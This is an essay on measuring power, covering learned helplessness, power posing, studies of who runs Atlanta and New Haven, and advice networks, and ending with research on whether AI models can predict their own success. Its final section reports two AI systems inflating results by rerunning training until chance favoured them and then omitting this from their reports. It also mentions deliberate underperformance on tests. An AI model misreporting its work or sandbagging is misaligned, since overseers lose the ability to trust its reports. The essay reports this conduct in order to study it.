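For decades, the best-known example of a belief destroying a power was *learned helplessness*. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the experiments behind it. On the first day, researchers strapped a dog into a hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks that it could not stop. The next day they put it in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier. Of about 150 dogs, two thirds never learned to escape. A typical dog ran around for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock ended. About 95% of dogs that hadn't received the earlier shocks learned to escape efficiently.

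In one experiment, eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Eight others received the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. The next day, the dogs whose panel had worked escaped shocks easily, while six of the other eight failed completely, so pain alone didn't explain the difference.

The helpless dogs could still jump. Some crossed the barrier between trials, and a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump across when an experimenter opened the door at the end of the session. Maier and Seligman concluded that the dogs had correctly learned in the hammock that nothing they did made any difference, and expected the same in the box, even though jumping the barrier there would have ended the shock.

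Maier and Seligman thought this expectation discouraged animals from trying and also interfered with learning. Even an animal that responded and got relief often had trouble learning that its response had worked. This is closer to a loss of ability than a loss of effort, because the animal will be no better at escaping next time. They described a similar pattern in people. A student who had faced unsolvable problems failed ten of the first eleven anagrams in a series, apparently giving up early on eight of them. He then slowly solved six in a row before he noticed that the anagrams all had the same letter order.

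Maier and Seligman have since reversed their explanation. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) argue that a long series of shocks strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes an animal passive without its having to learn that it is helpless. The animal can, however, learn that it has control. Circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect the control and quiet the brainstem cells.

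The main evidence comes from rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. When researchers shut down part of the prefrontal cortex during the shocks, the rats turned the wheel as efficiently as before, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. When researchers activated the same area in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped well. So the protection against later passivity depended on the brain's response to control.

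This makes the dogs a less convincing example of false belief. If shocks cause passivity directly, a dog that lies down in the box may have no belief about its power. The new theory also explains why the effect wears off in two or three days, which would be puzzling if the dogs had learned something about the world. It is less clear that the theory fits the students, since an unsolvable puzzle is not much like a long series of shocks.

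Detecting control seems to increase effort. A week after rats had learned to control shocks by turning a wheel, they spent more time on the one warm spot of a cold cage floor and pushed back more often when rivals tried to take it. But most of this work used male rats. Control didn't protect females, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, using different brain circuits. Baratta and colleagues suggest that therapists should build patients' sense of mastery, but they acknowledge that applying the rat findings to people is speculative.

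### Two minutes with your feet on the desk

Research on "power posing" tried to change how powerful people feel without giving them any new skills, money or followers. In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) had 42 people hold two poses for a minute each. Some held expansive poses, such as sitting with their feet on a desk, and others kept their limbs close to their bodies. The researchers concluded that a person could use expansive poses to "instantly become more powerful".

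Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people. Participants held each pose for three minutes and got their instructions by computer, so the experimenter didn't know who was doing which pose. The table compares people in expansive poses with people in closed ones.

| Measure | 2010, 42 people | 2015, 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of power (1 to 4) | 0.74 points higher | 0.25 points higher |
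| Accepting a gamble | 86%, compared with 60% | No significant difference |
| Testosterone | Rose, but fell in closed poses | No significant difference |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone | Fell, but rose in closed poses | No significant difference |
| Choosing to compete for pay | Not tested | No significant difference |

Only the effect on feelings survived, and it was much smaller. In a statement that Decision Science News reprinted in *Power pose co-author*, Dana Carney, who led the 2010 study, wrote that she no longer believed in the effects. Her team had asked many questions about power and reported the ones that "worked". The team had also told participants straight away whether they had won the gamble, and winning can itself raise testosterone.

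Later reviews mostly support the same division between feelings and other outcomes. Körner, Schütz and their coauthors reviewed 128 studies with more than 10,000 participants and found that people in expansive or upright positions felt somewhat more confident and powerful. The effect on behavior almost disappeared after they adjusted for unpublished studies, and posture had hardly any effect on the body.

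Two rival reviews of power posing used *p-curve*, a method that looks for signs that researchers have reported only their successes. Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn found no good evidence that power posing works. Amy Cuddy and colleagues added more studies and found evidence that it affects feelings, but no evidence that it affects outcomes such as hormones and risk-taking. In *The inconsistency of p-curve*, Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens (2024) reran both analyses with different selections of results from the same papers. The conclusions changed with the selection, so neither review can settle the dispute.

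Even the effect on feelings may be partly an artifact. *A Bayesian model-averaged meta-analysis of the power pose effect* (Gronau, van Erp and colleagues, 2017) combined six preregistered studies. It found very strong evidence that people felt more powerful after a power pose, but only moderate evidence among participants who hadn't heard of the effect. Some of those who had heard of it may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Most studies also lacked a neutral pose for comparison. Emma Elkjær's review, which Aarhus University describes in *Power posing will not turn you into superwoman*, found no apparent difference between a power pose and a neutral one, so the effect may come from slouching making people feel weaker rather than from power poses making them feel stronger.

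If the effect on feelings is real, posing raises first-person power a little and barely changes effective capacity. But none of the measures in the table directly tests whether people could bring about more of what they wanted. Accepting an even bet, for example, doesn't give anyone influence over the die. Even if every result from 2010 had held up, the results would hardly have shown that the participants had become more powerful.

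The poses might still work through their effect on other people. Before the 2010 experiment, Carney and colleagues asked 95 people to rate how powerful each pose looked, from 1 to 7. The expansive poses averaged 5.39 and the closed ones 2.41, a far bigger gap than the poses produced in how powerful participants felt. Participants in the experiment held their poses alone in a room. In front of an audience, an expansive pose might attract the kind of deference Hobbes had in mind, or it might annoy people, since groups tend to dislike members who overrate their status.

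### Who can be wrong about the ruler?

Let $f(x)$ be an agent's real power, on a scale from 0 to 1, when everyone whose opinion affects it puts it at $x$. Their estimate is correct if $f(x)=x$. For the woman with the false memory, $f(x)$ is 0.001 whatever people think, so only an estimate of 0.001 is correct. For the ruler with 100 officers, $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$, so the officers would be right whether they all thought him powerless or all-powerful. If they all put his power at 0.8, they would be wrong, because it would be 1.

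When a reputation for strength provokes rivals, $f$ falls as $x$ rises. Suppose a country's real chance of defending itself is $0.9-0.5x$, where $x$ is the chance its neighbors give it, because they arm more heavily the stronger they think it is. If they estimate 0.9, they will arm until the real chance is 0.45. If they estimate 0.2, the real chance will be 0.8. Their estimate comes true only if it is 0.6.

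A definition that measures third-person power against the facts therefore works for the safe but not for the ruler, because the officers' beliefs help create the fact they would be measured against. One can still ask whether a belief would remain true if everyone who mattered held it.

An outsider can be wrong about someone's power without changing it. Suppose a foreign diplomat reports to his government that a ruler is powerless, while all of the ruler's 100 officers obey him. No officer knows or cares what the diplomat thinks, so the report is just a mistake. But if it leaks and the officers believe it, they will stop obeying and the report will become true. A researcher who publishes a list of the most powerful people in a town could affect their power in the same way.

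## Can power be measured by asking people who has it?

American social scientists argued for decades about how to identify the most powerful people in a town. In Atlanta, the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-informed people who the city's leaders were, and found a small group of businessmen at the top. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought such questions reveal only who has a reputation for power. He examined who got their way in particular decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and found different leaders for different issues.

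### Forty names in Atlanta

Hunter had run a neighborhood club for poor boys in Atlanta until his employers fired him in 1948 for allowing a speech against segregation in their building. He went back to the city as a doctoral student to find out where its policies came from, and published the results in *Community Power Structure* (1953).

In *Atlanta*, the sociologist Domhoff describes Hunter's procedure, which researchers later named the *reputational method*. Hunter collected lists of 175 prominent people in business, government, civic groups and high society. A panel of 14 judges who knew the city well picked the top leaders from these lists. Hunter took the 40 people with the most votes and managed to interview 27. He asked them who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and which two issues mattered most to the city.

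The 27 largely agreed that the list was right, but they suggested other people, and Hunter added the five who got at least four nominations. Most of the leaders were owners, executives and corporate lawyers who lived in the same neighborhood and belonged to the same clubs. Hunter concluded that they worked out policies over lunch or in private discussion groups, then left officials and civic organizations to carry them out. He thought the bankers might take the lead on one issue and the utility executives on another, and he didn't think that one man ran Atlanta or that its power formed a single pyramid.

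The answers depended on the question. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader in the city, but 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of the local power company as the best person to head a new policy committee. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national politics and left most local matters to his lawyers and vice presidents. Finding out who *could* get a new highway built therefore required a different question from finding out who *would*.

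### What were the judges reporting?

Dahl complained in 1958 that Hunter had not "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases" (quoted in *power structure research* on Domhoff's website, Who Rules America?). Two of Dahl's students, Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, developed the criticism in detail.

Critics argued that informants may repeat gossip. If 14 judges have all read the same newspaper profile of a banker, their votes for him amount to only one piece of evidence. Informants may also mistake status for power. They may assume that a man who chairs the charity ball and owns the largest house in town could get a school built, even if he has never tried. A general ranking also combines different kinds of power, though a builder with great influence over zoning may have none over schools.

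Polsby also objected that anyone who asks "Who runs this city?" assumes that somebody does. Most people will politely offer some names, even in a city that nobody runs. Even if 14 judges each picked ten names at random from a list of 175, about 33 people would get two or more votes, and a researcher who kept the 40 people with the most votes would have what looked like a ruling group.

But Hunter's informants agreed to a striking degree, and random votes wouldn't produce much agreement. The objection about presupposition therefore applies more to the existence of a list than to a strong consensus about who belongs on it, although shared gossip could still explain the consensus.

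### Counting decisions in New Haven

Dahl's alternative, the *decisional method*, starts with particular decisions and identifies who affected them. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he examined party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education. He credited people with "direct influence" if they successfully initiated a policy proposal or vetoed one. This test is stricter than counting how often someone is on the winning side, because people can win by luck, as some of the students did in Magee's color experiment.

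Dahl found that New Haven's richest and most prominent businessmen had only limited direct influence on what the local government did. The city's 50 largest property owners were less than one sixteenth of 1% of the taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of its property, so they should have dominated its decisions if power simply followed wealth.

Dahl also found that influence was far from equal. Only a few people had much direct influence over any given kind of decision, and most citizens had very little or none. But the leaders varied by area, and an advantage in one resource, such as money, no longer tended to bring an advantage in others, such as popularity with voters. Dahl called this a system of "dispersed inequalities", and scholars who shared his view became known as pluralists.

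Dahl considered whether a group of businessmen secretly controlled the officials. His team interviewed 50 prominent citizens who had taken part in various decisions, and none hinted at such a group. Several years of investigation also found no trace of one. Dahl added that in cities where businessmen supposedly ruled in secret, scholars and reporters had found them without much trouble.

This is fairly good evidence that New Haven had nothing like the lunches and private clubs that Hunter described. It is weaker evidence against influence that requires no meetings. If officials avoided certain proposals because they already knew the largest employers would oppose them, there would have been no conspiracy for anyone to hint at.

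### The fight that never happens

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl's approach could identify power only when someone visibly exercised it (Parietti 2015, *On the Concept of Power*). Powerful people can also keep a matter off the agenda, sometimes without doing anything, because others foresee how they would respond. Political scientists call this the problem of *anticipated reactions*.

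Counting decisions can miss much of an actor's power. A council member might think of ten measures that the local steel mill would dislike. She drops eight because she expects the mill to fight them, and proposes the other two. The mill opposes both, and both pass. A researcher who counts decisions will record two defeats for the mill and no victories, although the mill got what it wanted on eight of the ten measures.

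The mill might not have been able to defeat any of the ten. If so, it got its way because people believed it was powerful, and Hobbes thought such a belief could itself give power. Matthew Crenson described a similar situation in a 1971 book about air pollution. East Chicago, Indiana, passed a law to control its smoke in 1949, but neighboring Gary, where U.S. Steel was by far the largest employer, didn't do so until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had helped keep the issue from coming up in Gary, though the company did little openly to prevent it.

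Anticipated reactions can also give power to people with no money or office. Dahl acknowledged in *Who Governs?* that elected leaders constantly think about what voters will accept. He believed this gave most citizens a moderate amount of "indirect influence", which his count of proposals and vetoes left out. Hunter found that businessmen in Atlanta often dropped an idea in private if they expected civic groups or the public to resist it. These groups had stopped a policy without knowing it, and a researcher who read the council's minutes wouldn't know either.

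Steven Lukes went further in 1974 and argued that power can shape what people want, or what they think is possible, so that they never have a grievance to raise. Dahl had already written that leaders both respond to people's preferences and influence them, and that direct evidence probably could not separate the two effects at the time. Lukes's proposal requires that separation, because a researcher has to say what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them.

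Polsby objected that countless things don't happen in any city, and that a researcher needs some reason to blame any one of them on somebody's power. One reasonable approach is to look for complaints people have that never become public issues. Hunter's interviews offer some evidence of this kind. When he asked top leaders to name the two main issues facing Atlanta, 23 of 26 mentioned a plan for downtown growth, and at most a handful mentioned housing or schools. Black leaders, whom he interviewed separately, named better schools and housing as the main issues. Their priorities differed from those of the men who set policy, and a researcher can see this from their answers without guessing at hidden wishes.

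Even when a decision is made openly, it can be hard to tell who won. The political scientist Clarence Stone studied urban renewal in Atlanta between 1950 and 1970. In November 1966, after protests and some disorder in Black neighborhoods, the mayor announced a goal of 17,000 new homes for people with low and moderate incomes, 9,800 of them within two years. A researcher who judged the outcome that month would have credited the neighborhoods with a great victory, but the city built only a few thousand of the homes. Officials blamed opposition from neighborhoods, but Stone thought a lack of support from business leaders mattered more.

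### Several methods in one city

Hunter and Dahl used different methods in different cities, so their results alone can't show whether their findings differ because of the methods or the cities. *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics* (1963) offers a third explanation, that the two schools began with different assumptions about what they were studying. Using more than one method in the same place would be a better test.

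Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg (1963), in *Locating leaders in local communities*, made four separate lists of leaders in Syracuse, New York, based on reputation, formal position, social activity and participation in actual decisions. The lists based on reputation and position named largely the same people, most of them heads of the city's biggest organizations. Both overlapped much less with the list based on participation in decisions.

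This supports the suspicion that informants infer power from job titles. But it doesn't show that the reputed leaders were powerless. Some active participants worked for companies that those leaders ran. A company president who never attended a meeting may have got what he wanted through an employee who did, and a list of participants would leave the president out.

M. Kent Jennings ran a similar check in Atlanta, published in 1964. Domhoff reports that the list of "perceived influentials" in Jennings's main study included 57 of the 59 names from his pilot study, and 23 of the top 27 from Hunter's study several years earlier. This consistency doesn't show that the method is accurate, since a persistent rumor would also produce similar lists each time. More informatively, Jennings found that most of these people were influential in at least one of the issues he examined, and that those with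 the strongest reputations generally seemed to have more influence than the rest. He concluded that the method was less reliable than its supporters thought, but also less misleading than its critics claimed.

Domhoff, who openly sides with Hunter, goes too far in calling Jennings's results a complete vindication, because checking the people on a list can't show how many others should be on it. If 30 of the 40 people on a list have real influence, the list is 75% correct, but it still misses 70 people if the city has 100 influential people. Jennings himself reported that the method missed local manufacturers and the managers of national companies' branch plants, whom he regarded as the city's economic leaders. Domhoff replies that these people care less about city politics than downtown landowners do, which may be true but would need separate evidence.

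### Who goes to whom for advice?

People who work together every day should be better judges of each other's power than a panel judging a whole city. In a study published in 1990, David Krackhardt tested what such colleagues know by asking 33 employees of a small firm that maintained information systems to describe the firm's whole advice network. Each employee answered the same question about everyone, including themselves: "Who would this person go to for help or advice at work?" They did the same for friendships.

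In a small office of 33 people, there are $33\times 32=1{,}056$ possible links from someone who seeks advice to someone who gives it. *A Latent Space Model for Cognitive Social Structures Data* (Sosa and Rodríguez, 2017), which reanalyzed the answers, reports that one employee saw 27 of these links and another saw 430.

Krackhardt compared each employee's picture of the network with the "actual" network, which he built from the reports of the people directly involved in each link. He also asked employees to rate each other's power. *The latent cognitive structures of social networks* (2023) recounts that colleagues saw employees with a more accurate picture of the advice network as more powerful, even after Krackhardt allowed for rank and position in the network, but that accuracy about friendships made no difference.

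An accurate picture of who has power could plausibly increase a person's own power. Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, point out that someone who wants to get a plan approved needs to know who the powerful people are, whom each of them influences, and whether they tend to act together. An employee who knows that the head of engineering always consults a particular technician can talk to the technician first. This knowledge would raise her effective capacity without a new title or a larger budget.

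But causation could also run the other way. If everyone goes to a powerful person for advice, she will learn who needs advice and from whom. Aslarus, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Early insight into social network structure predicts climbing the social ladder*, note that studies of a network at a single moment can't distinguish these explanations, so they followed 187 first-year college students who had arrived without existing friendships through an academic year.

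By spring, new people held 18 of the 20 most influential positions. Students who had understood in the fall which groups their classmates belonged to were more likely to have gained influence, even after adjusting for how outgoing they were and how many friends they already had. Knowing exactly who was friends with whom had no clear effect after the same adjustments. By spring, when the network had settled, the most influential students did know the most about particular friendships, so position may also bring knowledge. However, the researchers defined "influence" as having well-connected friends and did not test whether these students could change what others did.

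Formal rank doesn't seem to bring the same accuracy. In *Individuals' Formal Power in Groups and Their Social Network Accuracy*, Marineau, Labianca and colleagues (2013) cite one study in which people in higher positions had a less accurate picture of advice and friendship, and another in which people with more power made more mistakes when learning a network. In their own study of 39 people at a call center, managers were more accurate than other employees about who disliked whom across the whole network, but not about friendship or trust. Neither group did well. On average, of the friendships that existed or that a person believed existed, only 14% were both real and known to that person.

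These results are compatible with Krackhardt's, because a manager's rank differs from a colleague's reputation for power. The results also help explain why a reputation ranking can disagree with an organization chart, even in a small office.

The "actual" network is less certain than its name suggests because researchers build it from people's reports. Sosa and Rodríguez consider another version, which counts a link if at least half of the employees believe it exists. Compared with this consensus, many employees overestimated how many connections they had. But the consensus also tended to give people fewer connections than their typical colleague gave them. Suppose ten people could be going to Nadia for advice, and each of her colleagues thinks that four of them do, but the colleagues disagree about which four. If the guesses are evenly spread, about 40% of the colleagues believe each link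 exists, which is too few for the consensus network to count any of them. Nadia would then look overconfident if she said that four people ask her for advice, even though every colleague gives the same number.

### What each instrument measures

The table lists each way of measuring power with the quantity it comes closest to measuring. Self-report scales include the questionnaire on people's sense of power.

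| Instrument | Closest quantity | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report scale | First-person power | Power the person doesn't know about |
| Reputation ranking | Third-person power | People the informants have never noticed |
| Count of decisions won | Effective capacity, in the disputes that took place | Anticipated reactions and matters kept off the agenda |
| Inventory of resources | Best-case capacity, so far as it depends on those resources | Charm, know-how and other people's loyalty |

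A count of decisions is the only one of these measures that records what happened when someone tried to get something done. But effective capacity also covers attempts a person hasn't made yet, and people often avoid attempts they expect to fail. A politician who proposes only what is sure to pass may therefore have a better record than a bolder colleague with more influence.

Researchers can inventory money, votes or staff without relying on anyone's opinion, but Sturm and Antonakis warn against defining power as control over valued resources. A charismatic leader can move people without paying or threatening them. And if someone has promised to help a friend and would never break her word, the friend has power over her that a list of his property would not show. New Haven's largest property owners would have ranked near the top of any such list, but an inventory can also overstate what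 people will achieve, because they may use their resources badly or not at all.

The four instruments can give very different results for the same person. The club treasurer from the earlier example has to sign every payment, but most members take her for a clerk. If she thinks her signature is a formality and has never refused to give it, she will rate her own power as low, the members will leave her off their list of leaders, and the club's minutes will show that she has never blocked anything. Only someone who reads the club's rules will discover that she could stop any payment. If a friend explains the rules to her, her rating of her own power may rise the same day, but her reputation and record will not change until she refuses to sign something.

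## Do AI systems know what they can do?

Psychologists seldom know a person's real chance of success, but AI researchers can give the same system hundreds of tasks, count how many it completes, and compare the results with the system's own predictions. Most of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the tasks are in programming, where automatic tests can check whether a solution works.

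### Asking a model for its chances

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task and gave a percentage chance that it would solve it in a single attempt. The researchers call this percentage *in-advance confidence*, and it is the model's first-person power over one outcome. They warned the model that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. The same model attempted the task in a separate run.

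Many newer models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. Barkan and colleagues switched this off, because otherwise a model could have solved the task there and then reported on work it had already done.

Two measures show different kinds of error in a model's predictions of its own success. *Overconfidence* is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate the tasks the model can do from those it can't. To measure discrimination, researchers pair each task the model solved with each one it failed, and calculate how often the model gave the solved task the higher estimate, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

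Suppose three models each solve half of their tasks.

| Model | Estimate for tasks it can do | Estimate for tasks it can't do | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 40 points | 1 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 45 points | 0.5 |

Model A is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows how it reports confidence can treat a 95% estimate that it will succeed at a task as a "yes" and an 85% estimate as a "no". Model B's estimates are right on average but useless for choosing which tasks to give it.

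All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success. The Claude family was an exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers did not compare the models with human programmers, but they cite a study of trivia and picture questions in which language models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

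### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, each model played a contractor. It received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. If the chance of success is $p$, the average profit from accepting is

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 1=2p-1$$

so a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

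Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They built one sequence for each of the $2^9=512$ possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine offers. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, as would declining every offer. A contractor with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per offer.

After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its program had worked, and it could see all its earlier results. The instructions told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. All the models still remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose.

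The models whose profits rose most had barely improved their discrimination. They earned more mainly because they turned down more work. Model A in the table could do the same. With a cutoff of 50%, it accepts every task and earns nothing. If it raises the cutoff to 90%, it earns the full 50 cents per offer, even though its ratings of the tasks haven't changed.

The models chose sensibly given their inflated estimates. Each usually accepted offers when its estimated chance of success was above some cutoff and declined the rest, and the cutoffs were consistent with risk aversion. Suppose a model's cutoff is 70% and it puts its chances at 80% when they are really 50%. Accepting is reasonable because it expects to make 60 cents on average, even though it will actually average nothing. The stated percentage also predicts what the model will do, which supports treating it as something like a belief.

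The experiment may overstate how well the models can tell tasks they can do from tasks they can't, because it left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A real contractor's hardest decisions are probably about jobs like those, rather than jobs that everyone or no one can do.

### Before, during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues found that working on a task did not reliably help models judge their chance of success. They used 499 longer tasks, in which a model had to fix a reported problem in existing software. The model could use up to 70 commands, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before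 acting did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks, which typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code but not run it. The estimates are first-person only in a loose sense, because the copy that made them had not done the work itself.

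| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Surprisingly, seeing the finished work gave the estimating copy of each model no clear advantage in telling good solutions from bad ones. Discrimination was slightly better before the work than after it for all three models, with the largest difference for Claude (0.64 before, 0.55 after). With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

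One task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, suggests an explanation. Before the work began, the estimating copy estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a solution that looked sensible, but the solution failed. The plausible answer seems to have distracted the model from the reason the task was hard.

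Claude's estimates during the work fell instead of rising, from an average of 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. The actual success rate was 27%, so the average must have been about right at some point in the second half. But Claude's ability to tell successes from failures (its discrimination) had already fallen from 0.62 to 0.52, close to chance. It had become more pessimistic about nearly all the tasks, including those that were going well.

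Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Sonnet models. In their experiment, the model doing the task judged its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model judge it. That may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues lowered the estimates by telling a reviewer to search for flaws before estimating whether a solution was correct. An ordinary reviewer was asked only for the estimate. The change matters because a wrong solution usually shares many features with a right one, so a reviewer looking for reasons to approve it will find some.

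In one task, an online library's search results had to include a new identifier for books. The solution added the identifier to the list of items the program fetched. This looked right to the ordinary reviewer, which gave the solution an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later step would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it a 25% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer was right, and the solution failed.

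But a reviewer told to find faults might simply lower its estimate for every solution. The estimates would then be closer to the truth only because most of the solutions were bad. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for solutions that worked and for solutions that didn't.

| Model | Fall for working solutions | Fall for failed solutions | Discrimination, ordinary review | Discrimination, bug search |
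|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, searching for bugs only lowered the estimates overall. Subtracting 12 points from every ordinary estimate would have worked just as well without the search. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, since their estimates fell further for solutions that failed than for those that passed, but the evidence for this is weaker because neither model's result was statistically significant.

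Agreement among the three models was also a poor sign that they were right, even when they searched for bugs. When they predicted success or failure before the work, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they searched for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Judging another model's work

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge both models' solutions to 25 tasks. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions, so a preference for their own work can't explain the overconfidence. GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own solutions and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini's confidence averaged 72% for its own solutions and 91% for GPT's. The researchers interpreted this as GPT favoring its own work and Gemini favoring GPT's.

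A simpler explanation for the same numbers may be that both judges recognized GPT's solutions as better overall but overrated both models' work. They rated GPT's solutions about 20 points above Gemini's, and GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks, by 35% to 22%.

Other evidence of self-preference is stronger. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models. More capable models in the study were no less biased toward their own output, and could be more biased.

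### Small models and a large one

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. Each model made 32 separate attempts at each of 100 tasks, which involved typing commands to configure systems, repair code or process data. Each model also predicted its chance of success from the task description alone. The predicted rates below are the actual rate plus the overconfidence that the researchers report.

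| Model | Actual success per attempt | Predicted success | Overconfidence | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 92% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 85% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, but it also had the highest success rate, 73%, so it couldn't overestimate that rate by more than 27 points. Both GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B failed about twice as often as they predicted. GLM-5.2 predicted a failure rate of 14% and failed 27% of the time, while Tmax-9B predicted 23% and failed 45% of the time. So although GLM-5.2 is much better at the tasks, its predictions of how often it will fail aren't clearly more realistic than Tmax-9B's.

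Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on this kind of work. The training raised its success rate by 13 points and lowered its predictions of success by only about 3, so its overconfidence fell mostly because its capacity increased.

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chances at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Suvarna and colleagues also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21. An outsider who knew only the model's overall record, and said 73% for every task, would score

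$$0.73\times(1-0.73)^2+0.27\times 0.73^2\approx 0.20$$

The outsider would do slightly better than the model without reading any of the tasks. The gap is wider in Kaddour and colleagues' study, where GPT's predictions before the work scored 0.33 and always guessing 35% would score about 0.23 (lower is better). A system's record is therefore a better guide for planning a budget than its own predictions. But those predictions can sometimes help someone choose between two tasks, which the record alone can't do.

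### What newer systems report about their work

There is more evidence about how newer systems describe finished work than about how well they predict success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, described giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published. After they excluded the parts that broke the rules and adjusted for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gains and Fable 5 had achieved none.

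Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote reports that implied they had succeeded, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Records of their reasoning show that both recognized the repeats would inflate their results. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

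A model isn't overconfident if it recognizes that its score is inflated. Its own estimate may be fairly accurate while readers of the report overestimate its ability. A report written to impress someone is therefore unreliable evidence of a model's first-person power. The contract experiment is better evidence because a model that overestimated itself there lost money, though only in a game.

A mistake by GPT-6 Astra looks more like genuine confusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

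### What a test leaves out

People who test AI systems can make the same mistake as GPT-6 Astra. A test score estimates a system's effective capacity with the particular instructions, tools and effort used in the test, so a low score may reflect those conditions.

Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of single attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. How much a user benefits from the extra attempts depends on who chooses among them. When Qwen3.5-9B chose the most promising of its own 32 attempts, the choice was correct 54% of the time. When GLM-5.2 chose from the same attempts, the figure was 65%. A test that allows one attempt therefore greatly understates what a small model can do for someone with a reliable automatic check, such as a safe's lock that opens only with the right code. It understates this much less for someone who has to trust the model's judgment.

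What an AI system can do also depends on its tools. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, to a standard a paying client would accept. When the index began, the best system completed 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, but the testers had also improved the software that connects models to their tools. Some of the increase may come from that software, so the older models might also have scored higher with it.

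A system may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could.

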